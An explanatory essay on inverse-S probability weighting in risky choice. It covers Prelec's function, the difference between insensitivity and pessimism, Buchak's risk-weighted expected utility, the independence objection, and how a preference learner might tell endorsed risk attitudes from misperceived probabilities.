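# Telling an endorsed attitude to risk from misperceived probabilities in people's choices

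## What is an inverse-S probability weighting curve, and what could it mean?

Probability weighting is the tendency to choose between risky options as if their probabilities differed from the stated ones. People usually give small chances of winning more weight than their stated probability, and large chances less. Plotting these weights against the stated probabilities gives a reversed S that is above the diagonal on the left, below it on the right, and fairly flat in between. Economists and psychologists have measured this inverse-S curve many times but still disagree about what it means. It may express an attitude to risk that people would still endorse after thinking it over, or it may come from an insensitive or noisy perception of the numbers, which they would be glad to correct. The disagreement matters to a preference learner, meaning an analyst or machine-learning system that tries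 to infer what a person wants from their choices and statements.

Suppose someone values a 5% chance of winning $100 the same as $13 in cash, and a 95% chance the same as $86.50. These amounts are the person's certainty equivalents for the two lotteries. Over many plays, the lotteries would pay an average of $5 and $95. The person would therefore pay more than twice the average return for the 5% chance, and would give up $8.50 of average return to avoid a 5% risk of getting nothing.

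### Expected utility and rank-dependent utility

Expected utility is the standard theory of choice under risk. Each outcome x has a utility u(x). For each option, the person multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the largest sum. Only the shape of u determines the person's attitude to risk. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person will prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100.

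Only a strange utility function could produce the two prices above. If u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, then u($13) must be 0.05 and u($86.50) must be 0.95. The first $13 therefore adds 5% of the utility of $100, the last $13.50 adds another 5%, and the $73.50 in between adds the remaining 90%. If the same person priced chances of $1,000 in the same proportions, the steep stretch would have to run from $130 to $865 instead.

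Expected utility cannot explain some other choices, whatever the utility function. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, give a version of a problem that Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 98% chance of $5 million. When both probabilities are divided by 100, most people prefer a 0.98% chance of $5 million to a 1% chance of $1 million. Under expected utility, the first choice implies u($1m) > 0.98·u($5m), and dividing both sides by 100 does not reverse the inequality. This shift towards the riskier option is called the common-ratio effect. Fehr-Duda and Epper report in their 2012 review that experimenters have replicated Allais's paradox many times, with real and hypothetical rewards and with small and large ones.

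Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin developed in 1982, keeps the utility function and changes what multiplies it. Order the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A probability weighting function w, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, applies to the probability of getting at least a given outcome, and each outcome receives the increase in w that it brings:

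V = Σᵢ [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)] · u(xᵢ)

For a lottery that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, this simplifies to w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y). If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. If utility is proportional to money, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning $100 is 100·w(p) dollars, so the two prices in the example imply that w(0.05) = 0.13 and w(0.95) = 0.865.

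The ranking starts to matter with three outcomes. Suppose the same person is offered a 5% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50 and a 5% chance of nothing. The $100 gets a weight of 0.13, the $50 gets w(0.95) − w(0.05) = 0.735, and the zero gets the remaining 0.135. Both extremes get more than twice their probability, and the middle outcome gets less than its 90%. One curve can therefore describe a person who buys both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain with the usual concave utility function. Cumulative prospect theory, the later form of the best-known descriptive theory of risky choice, weights outcomes in the same way, with separate curves for gains and losses.

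### Prelec's function

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a convenient formula for w from assumptions about preferences. The main one is that common-ratio shifts keep their structure when winning takes several independent successes in a row. The result has two parameters:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

When α = 0.65 and β = 1, the weight for p = 0.05 is found by raising −ln p = 2.996 to the power 0.65, which gives 2.040, and then taking exp(−2.040) = 0.130. For p = 0.95, −ln p is 0.0513, which becomes 0.145 when raised to the same power, so the weight is exp(−0.145) = 0.865. If utility is proportional to money, these weights give the $13 and $86.50 in the example, and the same formula gives the values between them.

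| Chance of $100 | Average payout | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $13.00 |
| 25% | $25 | $29.04 |
| 50% | $50 | $45.47 |
| 75% | $75 | $64.09 |
| 95% | $95 | $86.50 |

When β is 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at a probability of 1/e (about 37%) for any α, and its slope there equals α. As α approaches 1, the curve straightens into the diagonal, which corresponds to expected utility, and as α approaches 0, it approaches a step function that is flat everywhere except at the ends. Raising β lowers the weight at every probability between 0 and 1.

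The formula also shows where the common-ratio effect comes from. For the person in the example, halving the probability from certainty to an even chance reduces its weight to 45% of the original, while halving it from two in a million to one in a million reduces its weight only to 83%. Prelec remarks that the effect contradicts "expected utility but not common sense", since the gap between certainty and a coin toss seems enormous and the gap between one and two chances in a million seems negligible.

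### Flatness and height

A weighting curve can depart from the diagonal by being too flat, which is called likelihood insensitivity. In the example, moving from a 30% to a 60% chance raises the decision weight by only 20 points, from 0.32 to 0.52. A curve can also sit too low, giving the better outcomes little weight at any probability, which is called pessimism. The two are easy to confuse because either one makes a person undervalue a 95% chance.

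Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, separate insensitivity from pessimism by fitting a straight line, w(p) = c + sp, to the weights for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Their index of insensitivity is a = 1 − s, and their index of pessimism is b = 1 − s − 2c. The line is c above 0 at its left end and d = 1 − c − s below 1 at its right end, so a is the sum of the two gaps, c + d, and b is their difference, d − c. A line with gaps of 0.11 at both ends has a = 0.22 and b = 0, which is pure insensitivity. Shifting the line w(p) = p down by 0.11 gives a = 0 and b = 0.22, which is pure pessimism. For the five values in the table, the best-fitting line has a of about 0.21 and b of about 0.05, so the person in the example is insensitive and hardly pessimistic. Prelec's α and β separate the two features less cleanly, because α affects both.

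In their first experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues had 67 students choose between sure sums and bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with eight differently coloured balls. The index a was 0.19. The index b was −0.08, which is slightly optimistic but not significantly different from zero. The students overweighted chances of one, two and three in eight and weighted larger chances roughly correctly, so their curve had only the first half of the inverse-S shape. In a second experiment, with other students and real payments, a was 0.30 and b was −0.11 for known probabilities. Individuals varied a lot. Of the three students whose curves the paper shows, one was mostly pessimistic, one was mostly insensitive, and the third was both.

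### How common the curve is

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) used a statistical clustering model to sort participants in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese experiment into types by their behaviour. In all three data sets, roughly 80% of participants departed clearly from linear weighting. The other 20% or so weighted probabilities almost linearly and behaved essentially as if they maximised the average payout.

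The survey by Dimmock and colleagues covers about 2,700 people from a representative American panel, a broader group than the students in laboratory studies. Respondents chose between sure sums and lotteries with chances of winning from 5% to 88%. The 5% lottery paid $42 to winners and $6 otherwise, so its average payout was $7.80. Respondents valued it at about $8.35, or 7% more. They valued the 88% lottery at 28% less than its average payout. For each person, the researchers added up the percentages by which valuations fell short of the average payout at the three higher probabilities, then subtracted the total for the three lower ones. The result was positive, indicating an inverse-S, for 81% of respondents. When the researchers fitted Prelec's function instead, the share was 73%.

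Both shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because errors scattered evenly around zero would already put half of the respondents on the positive side. The overweighting was also mild at the low end. If utility is proportional to money, $8.35 implies a weight of about 6.5% on the 5% chance, half the figure in the example.

The broadest evidence comes from *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers. Its measure of sensitivity, which corresponds roughly to Prelec's α, is 1 for a person who responds fully to probability and lower for a flatter curve. The average is 0.68, so the example's 0.65 is typical. The average height of the curve is almost exactly neutral. The general pattern to explain is therefore flatness, while pessimism varies among people and groups.

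Some studies find no such curve. About 7.7% of the raw sensitivity estimates lie above 1, which means an S-shaped curve, with small chances underweighted. Imai and colleagues note that these estimates tend to be imprecise, and their statistical model pulls all of them back below 1. This adjustment is reasonable as a guess about the average, but it does not show that each exception was a fluke. Estimates also vary with the method of questioning. Studies that elicit certainty equivalents from lists of sure sums report sensitivity about 0.17 lower than studies that ask for plain choices between two options, and lists in which the probabilities vary from row to row sometimes produce no insensitivity. The studies being compared differ in other ways too, so the format may not be the whole cause.

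The decision weights inferred from people's choices also depend on the utility function assumed for money. In the same meta-analysis, the average utility function for gains is noticeably curved, close to u(x) = x^0.67. With that function, a price of $13 for a 5% chance of $100 would imply a decision weight of about 0.25. If utility were proportional to money, the same price would imply a weight of 0.13.

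### Three explanations

The first possible explanation is that the curve reflects the person's own considered attitude to risk, which would survive a full understanding of the probabilities and of where the choices lead. Losing after having a 95% chance of $100 is bitter, and someone who foresees this may sensibly give up $8.50 of average return to avoid it. Fehr-Duda and Epper point out that if people fear disappointment, their preferences will depend on the probabilities themselves. Disappointment does not explain the $13, though, unless the person also values the hope that comes with a long shot or cares especially about the best possible outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended weighting of this general form as rational, in a theory called risk-weighted expected utility.

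The second candidate is misperception. Someone may read "5%" correctly but have only a blurred sense of how likely that is, which drifts towards the middle of the scale. If the 5% registers as about 13%, then $13 is the right price for the probability they perceive, but that probability is wrong. Abdellaoui and colleagues lean towards this explanation, describing likelihood insensitivity as "a perceptual phenomenon" in which middling likelihoods all move towards fifty-fifty. Several recent models of cognitive noise, meaning random imprecision in how a mind represents quantities, produce a similar curve from the same idea.

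A person can also understand what 5% means and still not know how much a 5% chance of $100 is worth. Few people multiply the two numbers. They may settle for a figure that feels about right, and such figures tend to be too close to the middle of the range, so a lottery with an expected value of $5 is priced too high and one with an expected value of $95 too low. A calculator might help someone with this difficulty, but a better sense of probability would not. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ryan Oprea removed the risk but kept the complexity of the task, and the same insensitivity appeared.

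Specialists interpret much the same curve differently. Dimmock and colleagues conclude that it reflects preferences, based on comparisons across levels of education and financial knowledge. Imai and colleagues consider cognitive accounts the most promising way to explain why results vary so much between studies. Both kinds of explanation could apply to the same person. Someone might endorse their own pessimism but be unintentionally insensitive to differences in probability. There would then be reason to respect the pessimism, which affects the curve's height, but not the insensitivity, which flattens it.

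### Why a preference learner needs to know

For predicting choices, the explanation hardly matters as long as the circumstances stay the same. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) describes a system that learns what people want from a robot by asking them to compare pairs of actions with uncertain results. One version of the learner models people as maximizing expected utility, and another includes Prelec's one-parameter weighting function. A person who rejects an action with a 1% chance of a spill may dislike spills intensely, or may give the 1% a weight of nearly 7%, as the function does at the example's setting. A learner that leaves out the weighting will attribute the whole reaction to a dislike of spills.

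A good model of a person's choices isn't enough to tell a system how to act for them. Suppose a learner can buy the 5% ticket on the person's behalf for $10. If the $13 valuation expresses a considered attitude, the purchase is a bargain. If it comes from misperception or skipped arithmetic, and the person values money in proportion to its amount, the learner has spent $10 on something worth $5. In the first case, the learner should accept an offer of $90 for the 95% ticket. In the second, it should refuse, because the ticket pays $95 on average. The right help also depends on the mistake, since someone who misperceives 5% needs the probability presented better, while someone who cannot combine it with the payoff needs the calculation done for them.

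Dimmock and colleagues make a similar distinction for investors: teaching people about probability or financial markets would probably change their choices if the weighting came from misunderstanding, but not if it came from preference. Among stockholders in their survey, a one-standard-deviation stronger inverse-S was associated with portfolios that gave up an average of $2,504 a year in expected return for the risk taken, and $351 for the median stockholder. These figures are correlations, and a few large portfolios clearly drive the average. If the weighting reflects preference, these investors are knowingly giving up the return for a chance at riches, but if it reflects misunderstanding, they would want to be told about the loss.

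## Could a thoughtful person want to weight probabilities this way?

A person who understands exactly what a 95% chance means could still decide that it is worth much less than certainty. Lara Buchak makes the most developed case for such decisions in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, which sets out risk-weighted expected utility. Her arguments readily support caution, which lowers the weighting curve, but it is less clear that they support the inverse-S shape.

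### Risk-weighted expected utility

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) explains the theory with a choice between two jobs. A dull but stable job has a utility of 4 for certain. A start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximizer narrowly prefers it.

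Adding up improvements instead of outcomes gives the same total. The start-up guarantees a utility of at least 1. It offers an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1, which makes 1 + 0.8·3 + 0.3·2 + 0.01·1 = 4.01. Buchak's change is to apply a risk function r to these probabilities. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ standing for the probability of getting at least xᵢ, the value of a gamble is:

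REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

This is rank-dependent utility with the terms rearranged and w renamed r. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Quiggin meant it to describe how people choose, while Buchak means it as an account of how they may rationally choose.

The start-up's value depends heavily on r. The first three rows below follow Buchak's example, and the last uses the inverse-S curve of the person who pays $13 for a 5% chance of $100.

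| Risk function | Weight on 80% | Weight on 30% | Weight on 1% | Value of start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| r(p) = p² (convex) | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 3.10 |
| r(p) = √p (concave) | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4.88 |
| Prelec's, α = 0.65, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 3.77 |

Buchak calls a person with a convex function risk-avoidant, because as a benefit becomes less likely, the weight they give it falls faster than its probability. A person with a concave function is risk-inclined. The person with an inverse-S function gives the 1% chance a weight nearly seven times its probability, but still takes the stable job because they give the 20% chance of failure a weight of 31%.

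### Why the trade-off might be up to the person

Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that to choose well, people need to make three judgments: how much they value each outcome, how likely each action is to bring it about, and how far to favour being sure of something decent over having a chance of something excellent. Two people could agree on every utility and every probability and still differ on the third. Expected utility theory requires everyone to settle it the same way, which is to rank actions by their average utility. Buchak sees no reason why rationality should fix this trade-off when it does not fix what people value.

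She gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Under expected utility theory, both preferences have to come from a utility function that flattens out, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

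It also makes bad predictions about people like Bob. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone with such a utility function would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second no matter how large the gain.

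Bob does not think the coin is likely to fall against him. In Buchak's theory r is neither a belief nor a desire, and one of her axioms requires people's probabilities to stay the same whether an event would be good or bad for them. Her defence therefore applies to how people use the probabilities they believe, and does not cover someone who perceives a 5% chance as 13%.

### Reasons for an inverse-S

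As Easwaran states them, Buchak's formal requirements are only that the function be continuous and always rise from 0 to 1. The inverse-S meets them, but that isn't a reason to want it. Someone who cares most about the worst outcomes has a reason to use a convex function, and someone who cares most about the best has a reason to use a concave one. The inverse-S is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones, so a reason to use it would have to involve special concern for both the best and the worst outcomes.

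The Hurwicz criterion, an old rule for decisions under ignorance, is the extreme case of this concern. A person who follows it considers only the best outcome, with weight k, and the worst, with weight 1 − k. The matching risk function equals k everywhere between 0 and 1, like the step function at the flat extreme of Prelec's formula. Easwaran objects that the rule conflicts with Buchak's idea of reasoning from means to ends, because improving a middling outcome would add nothing to a gamble's value. An ordinary inverse-S function avoids this objection because improving any outcome adds some value to the gamble.

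Lopes (1986), in *Between Hope and Fear*, argues that decision weights reflect people's goals and not their perception of probabilities. Some people mainly want security and attend to the worst outcomes, while others mainly want potential and attend to the best. Lopes asked 14 graduate students to choose between lotteries with 100 tickets and an average prize of about $100, and to write down their reasons as they chose. In the "short shot", one ticket won nothing and 31 won the top prize of $130. In the "long shot", 31 tickets won nothing and one won $439. One cautious student took the short shot for its "greater chances of winning a little something". A bolder one took the long shot "for the chance of the higher prizes". Both could see how many tickets won each prize, and both reasons sound like aims a person could endorse.

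Either motive alone would bend the curve only one way. Lopes thinks everyone has both, but that the weaker one matters mainly when the stronger doesn't settle the choice. Some sensible policies serve both. In Lopes's account, subsistence farmers first plant enough food to live on and then plant riskier cash crops. This doesn't quite justify a weighting curve, though, because the farmer's rule depends on how much food the household needs. Lopes's weights likewise depend on the sizes of outcomes as well as their probabilities, so no single w(p) can express them.

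People's feelings while they wait for the outcome are a more direct reason. Lopes points out that a lottery ticket buys hope and insurance buys freedom from worry, whatever happens later. If a small chance is enough to dream about, and only something close to certainty ends the worry, both feelings will change quickly near the ends of the probability scale and slowly in the middle, which would produce an inverse-S. But this would justify the weighting only where the feelings occur. If a preference learner bought the $13 ticket without telling the person, and the draw took place at once, the person would get no hope for the extra $8.

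The middle of the curve is harder to defend. The person in the example would pay $13 to go from no chance to a 5% chance of $100, but only about $20 to go from 30% to 60%, which adds $30 to the average payout. People readily say they like having a chance or being sure, but it would be odd for someone to say they don't much care whether their chance is 30% or 60%.

Rablen (2023), in *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, tries to derive the curve from more basic preferences. In his model, people compare what they get with everything else that the same lottery could have given them, and falling short hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Take a chance p of winning a prize. Winning has probability p, and its comparison with getting nothing has weight 1 − p, so the pleasant comparisons add p(1 − p) times the prize. The unpleasant comparisons subtract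 the same amount multiplied by 1 + λ, where λ measures loss aversion. The net result is:

w(p) = p − λp(1 − p)

With λ = 0.5, a 5% chance gets a weight of 2.6% and a 95% chance gets 92.6%. Loss aversion alone thus gives a convex curve. This could explain some reluctance to rely on the 95% chance, but it makes the $13 ticket more puzzling. To get an inverse-S curve, Rablen has to add optimism by replacing p in the formula with a concave function π(p), which gives the better outcomes extra weight.

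A person probably would not endorse the optimism. Rablen describes an optimist as someone who tends to believe that a gamble will turn out well for them, which sounds like a false belief about a fair lottery. He also bases his assumption about very small probabilities on evidence that people have trouble perceiving them. The model also cannot fit the whole of a typical curve. Optimism makes π(p) at least as large as p, and λ must be below 1 to keep people from choosing plainly worse lotteries, so w(p) is always greater than p². A 95% chance must therefore get a weight above 0.9025, but the person in the example, whose utility is proportional to money, gives it 0.865.

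### Pessimism as a motive, insensitivity as a limitation

Many researchers attribute pessimism, shown by the height of the curve, to what people want, and insensitivity, shown by its flatness, to how well they handle probabilities. Rablen reports that Richard Gonzalez and George Wu interpret elevation as how attractive a person finds gambling and curvature as the person's ability to tell probabilities apart.

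Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, quotes an argument from his 2010 textbook on prospect theory that probability weighting has a cognitive source. People's weights follow the probabilities only loosely, and they overweight unlikely good outcomes as much as unlikely bad ones. A wish for safety would increase the weight on bad outcomes and a taste for long shots would increase the weight on good ones, so an equal increase in both suggests "perceptual and cognitive limitations, prior to any consideration of value". Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, similarly explain the pattern of weights by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people respond less to a change in probability the further it lies from impossibility or certainty.

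The equal overweighting is good evidence against a single motive, but hope and fear of similar strength would also produce it. The division into motive and limitation also has exceptions. People may be pessimistic by mistake if they wrongly suspect that a fair lottery is rigged. Insensitivity to changes in probability may also be deliberate, as when someone buys one ticket to have something to dream about and sees no point in a second. Some models of noisy perception imply that distorted weights can improve a person's choices, but this does not make the distortion an attitude to risk.

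People can also have a motive for something without endorsing it. Wakker considers all probability weighting irrational, including the pessimistic kind. Kahneman and Tversky took a similar view of their own theory, writing in a 1979 passage that Wakker quotes that its departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They meant both their decision weights and their assumption that people value changes in wealth instead of total wealth.

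Part of the trouble with the weights arose because the 1979 theory weighted the probability of each outcome separately. Suppose a lottery offers a 5% chance of $100 and another 5% chance of $99. If each 5% gets a weight of 0.13, the lottery is worth $25.87. A plain 10% chance of $100 gets a weight of 0.179 and is worth only $17.91, although it is clearly the better lottery. Rank-dependent utility avoids this mistake by giving the $99 only the difference between the weights for 10% and 5%, which is 0.049, so the first lottery is worth $17.86. The 1979 verdict therefore has less force against the later theories, including Buchak's.

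### The objection from independence

The main objection to any such weighting comes from the independence axiom, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on anything they have in common. The version of Allais's problem that Buchak uses can be described as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
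| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. But if the ticket drawn is one of 12 to 100, A gives the same prize as B, and C gives the same prize as D. If it is one of the first 11, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Only one ticket can be drawn, so it is hard to see why the prizes on the other tickets should matter. Wakker considers this mutual exclusiveness the reason independence is rational for risk in particular.

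Buchak replies that a prize can have the same value in two gambles but contribute differently to each gamble as a whole. In B, ticket 1 introduces the only chance of winning nothing, whereas in D winning nothing is already likely and ticket 1 makes it slightly more so. She compares this to taking $20 from one person to give another $10. We might accept that if the money went from the best-off person to the worst-off, and reject it in the other direction, without thinking that the value of a dollar had changed.

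Given suitable utilities, her formula allows the usual pair of choices if r(0.11) − r(0.10) is smaller than 1 − r(0.99). She describes this as a case for a convex function, but the inverse-S person in the example also meets the condition, since the two differences are 0.009 and 0.049. We therefore cannot tell from Allais's choices whether a person's function is convex or inverse-S.

Critics also charge that people who weight probabilities this way will accept sure losses. Suppose 20 tickets each cover a different 5% of the outcomes in a single draw for $100. Someone who pays $13 for each will spend $260 on a certain $100. Buchak rejects the charge. Under her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person should value all their tickets together as one gamble. Once they hold one ticket, a second raises their chance of winning from 5% to 10% and is worth only about $5 to them, so continuing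 to pay $13 per ticket would be a mistake.

In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed says Buchak accepts that maximizing expected utility is sufficient for rational preference but denies that it is necessary. A preference learner does not have to settle that dispute in general. Independence counts against every curved risk function, so it gives no reason to respect pessimism while correcting insensitivity. The learner can, however, find out how a particular person responds to the argument about the tickets. Someone who then wants to revise their choices does not endorse their weighting, while someone who answers as Buchak does has given a reason for it.

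### A working test of endorsement

Before counting a person's weighting as endorsed, a preference learner should check whether the person understands the gamble correctly, keeps the same weighting when the gamble is described in equivalent ways, still holds it after reflection, and recognises the reasons for it. Each of these checks can mislead when used alone.

Correct understanding means that the person knows the probabilities, the payoffs and what their choice costs them. Someone paying $13 for the 5% ticket should know that they will lose $8 on average. This rules out simple misreadings, but it doesn't show that the person used the knowledge when choosing. Someone can explain correctly what 5% means and still say $13 because the figure feels about right.

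An endorsed weighting should also stay the same when only the description changes. A 5% chance of winning, one ticket in 20 and a 95% chance of getting nothing all describe the same lottery. If a person offers $13 for it under one description and $6 under another, no settled attitude to risk explains both prices. But consistent answers don't rule out error, because a person may misperceive the probability in the same way under every description. Inconsistent answers can also have causes other than misperception. The person may be close to indifferent, or one wording may remind them of a disappointment that they would really feel.

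People reflecting on this question should consider the average payouts, problems like Allais's and the arguments on both sides. Experimenters can test whether people stand by their choices by showing them the ones that conflict and letting them revise. But people sometimes keep a choice out of stubbornness, or change it because they think the experimenter expects them to. A persuasive AI system might be able to talk the same person into either answer.

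The person need not have thought of the reasons unaided, but the reasons should fit the part of the curve in question. "I want to be sure of getting something" is a good reason to pay to remove the last 5% of risk, but it doesn't justify caring little about the difference between 30% and 60%. Lopes collected the students' reasons at the moment of choice because people's later accounts of their thinking are unreliable. Even then, people may invent a reason to fit a choice they have already made. Others have steady preferences they can't explain, as most people do about food, so the lack of a stated reason should count less against endorsement than a misunderstanding or a change of mind.

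## Can choices alone reveal which explanation is true?

Choices between tickets that each offer one prize cannot show whether a person weights the stated probabilities or misperceives them, however many a preference learner observes. Lotteries with several prizes can expose some kinds of misperception. Another kind produces exactly the same choices as rank-dependent utility, so the learner also needs evidence other than choices between lotteries.

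### Two people who always choose alike

Suppose Clara and David have the same utility function u, with u(0) = 0. Each looks at a ticket that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise. Clara knows the probability is p but gives it the weight w(p). David maximizes expected utility but believes the probability is w(p).

Clara: w(p)·u(x) + [1 − w(p)]·u(0) = w(p)·u(x)

David: w(p)·u(x) + [1 − w(p)]·u(0) = w(p)·u(x)

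The two lines are the same, although w(p) is a decision weight for Clara and a belief for David. They will therefore give the same certainty equivalent for every such ticket and make the same choice between any two. With Prelec's function at α = 0.65 and utility proportional to money, both will pay up to $13 for a 5% chance of $100. If a learner bought that ticket for each of them at $10, Clara would be glad to have it, but David would want his money back once he understood the odds.

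Many people could fall between these two. Suppose Eva perceives p as g(p) and then gives her perceived probability the weight v. Her choices reveal only the combination v(g(p)), and for any continuous, increasing g that runs from 0 to 1, some v makes the combination equal w. If g and v are both Prelec functions with β = 1, their exponents multiply to give α. An α of 0.65 could therefore come entirely from attitude, entirely from perception, or equally from both, with an exponent of about 0.81 in each. Once Eva perceived the 5% correctly, she would value the ticket she had priced at $13 at $13 if α came entirely from attitude, $5 if it came entirely from perception, and $8.87 if it came equally from both.

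Choices between one-prize tickets can't determine even the weighting curve. Wakker (2023) points out in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* that raising both w(p) and u(x) to the same power leaves every choice between such tickets unchanged. The $13 price therefore fits a weight of 0.13 or 0.25, depending on the utility function, and more tickets of this kind can't show which is right. Lotteries with two prizes above zero can, because raising a sum to a power differs from raising each of its parts to that power. They still can't distinguish Clara from David, because whatever u and w the learner finds will be the same for both.

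### Lotteries with several prizes

Once a lottery has more than one prize, David's choices depend on exactly what he misperceives. He might misjudge his chance of getting at least each prize. With the prizes ordered from best to worst and Pᵢ standing for p₁ + … + pᵢ, he believes that his chance of getting at least xᵢ is w(Pᵢ). His believed chance of getting exactly xᵢ is then:

qᵢ = w(Pᵢ) − w(Pᵢ₋₁)

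These beliefs are never negative and sum to w(1) − w(0) = 1, so they are valid probabilities. David's expected utility is the sum of qᵢ·u(xᵢ), which is the formula for rank-dependent utility. So he will choose as Clara does from any set of lotteries, however many prizes they have.

His beliefs would be peculiar, though, because the chance he gave a prize would depend on how it ranked among the others. In a lottery with a 5% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50 and a 5% chance of nothing, he would put his chance of winning the $100 at 13%. If the $50 prize rose to $150, the $100 would become the second-best prize, and he would put the chance of winning it at w(0.95) − w(0.90), or about 7%. Someone could make that mistake by misjudging the chance of getting at least a given amount, but not by simply reading 5% as about 13%.

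This simpler misreader distorts each stated probability separately and values a lottery at the sum of w(pᵢ)·u(xᵢ). Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a 20-sided die shows a 1 or a 2. The simpler misreader values the ticket at 100·w(0.10), or about $17.90, if it is described as a 10% chance of $100, but at 100·(0.13 + 0.13), or about $26, if it is described as two 5% chances, one for each number. Clara's weights depend on rank, so she pays $17.90 under both descriptions.

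The misreader's weights for the two wins and the 90% chance of nothing add up to 1.05, so they cannot all be beliefs about one roll of the die. Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes little difference. The split ticket would then be worth $24.68 and the undivided one $18.42.

A learner can therefore ask for both prices. No attitude to risk explains a jump from $18 to $26, because both descriptions give the same chance of the same prize. The learner can conclude less from equal prices, because a buyer may add 5% and 5% first and then misjudge how likely 10% is, or may misjudge cumulative chances as David does.

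Experimenters have often found that people value a lottery differently when a chance is split, such as when a 60% chance of $20 is described as two 30% chances of $20. Of 17 papers that Wakker lists, nine mostly found that people valued lotteries of gains more after a split, three mostly found the opposite, and five found both about equally often. Misreading each probability separately would explain the most common result, but so would attention, since a prize listed twice is harder to overlook.

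People cannot be distorting each probability separately in lotteries with many outcomes. In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) consider a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing and 99 other outcomes, each with a 1% chance and each worth very slightly more than 1. Under standard estimates of the weights, distorting each probability separately gives this lottery a value of 6.90, more than six times the most it can pay.

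### The dispute over rank dependence

Buchak's theory requires weights that depend on an outcome's rank, whereas simple misreading of probabilities requires weights that don't. Existing data on prices could not easily settle which weights people use. In *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) note that whether Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 data appear rank-dependent varies with the assumed shape of the utility function. *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020) presents a test they designed to avoid most assumptions about utility.

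Each lottery in the main experiment paid an amount X with probability p, $24 with probability 0.3, and $18 otherwise. The experimenters raised the $24 to $29 and found how far the $18 had to fall to cancel the improvement. This equalizing reduction shows how much weight the $24 prize gets compared with the $18 prize. They then repeated the procedure with different values of X.

If weights do not depend on rank, X should not affect the equalizing reduction, because X is the same before and after the change. Under rank-dependent utility, X matters because it affects the rank of the $24 prize, which is second when X is above $29 and first when X is between $18 and $24. With p = 0.4, the weight on the $24 prize is w(0.7) − w(0.4) in the first case and w(0.3) in the second. For the person with α = 0.65, these weights are 0.21 and 0.32, while the weight on $18 stays at 0.40. The equalizing reduction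 should therefore be about $2.63 when X is the best prize and about $4.04 when it is in the middle.

On average, participants' answers changed by no more than 3% in either direction at any of the probabilities tested. Yet the same participants priced ordinary lotteries with the usual inverse-S pattern, which implied that the reductions would be 22% to 46% smaller when X became the best prize.

Simple misreading did no better in a further experiment. Bernheim and Sprenger split one prize into two slightly different prizes, each with half the probability. Separate distortion predicts a sudden rise in value, like the rise from $17.90 to $26, and rank-dependent utility predicts no jump, but the valuations dropped. They suggest that people weight probabilities separately but also dislike lotteries with more outcomes. If so, a learner could miss separate misreading in the split-ticket test, because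 a dislike of extra outcomes might cancel the extra weight.

In their reply, Abdellaoui and colleagues argue that the experiment measured shortcuts rather than preferences. Participants answered 980 questions about nearly identical lotteries, and careful thought could gain them only a modest chance of a few more dollars. The amount X appeared prominently in both options, so participants could save effort by ignoring it. The reply also cites a 1997 experiment by Weber and Kirsner, who asked for prices to prevent this shortcut and did find rank dependence. Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg also found it in a 2007 study with larger differences between payoffs. However, they found that some weights changed when no rank had changed, which contradicts rank-dependent utility.

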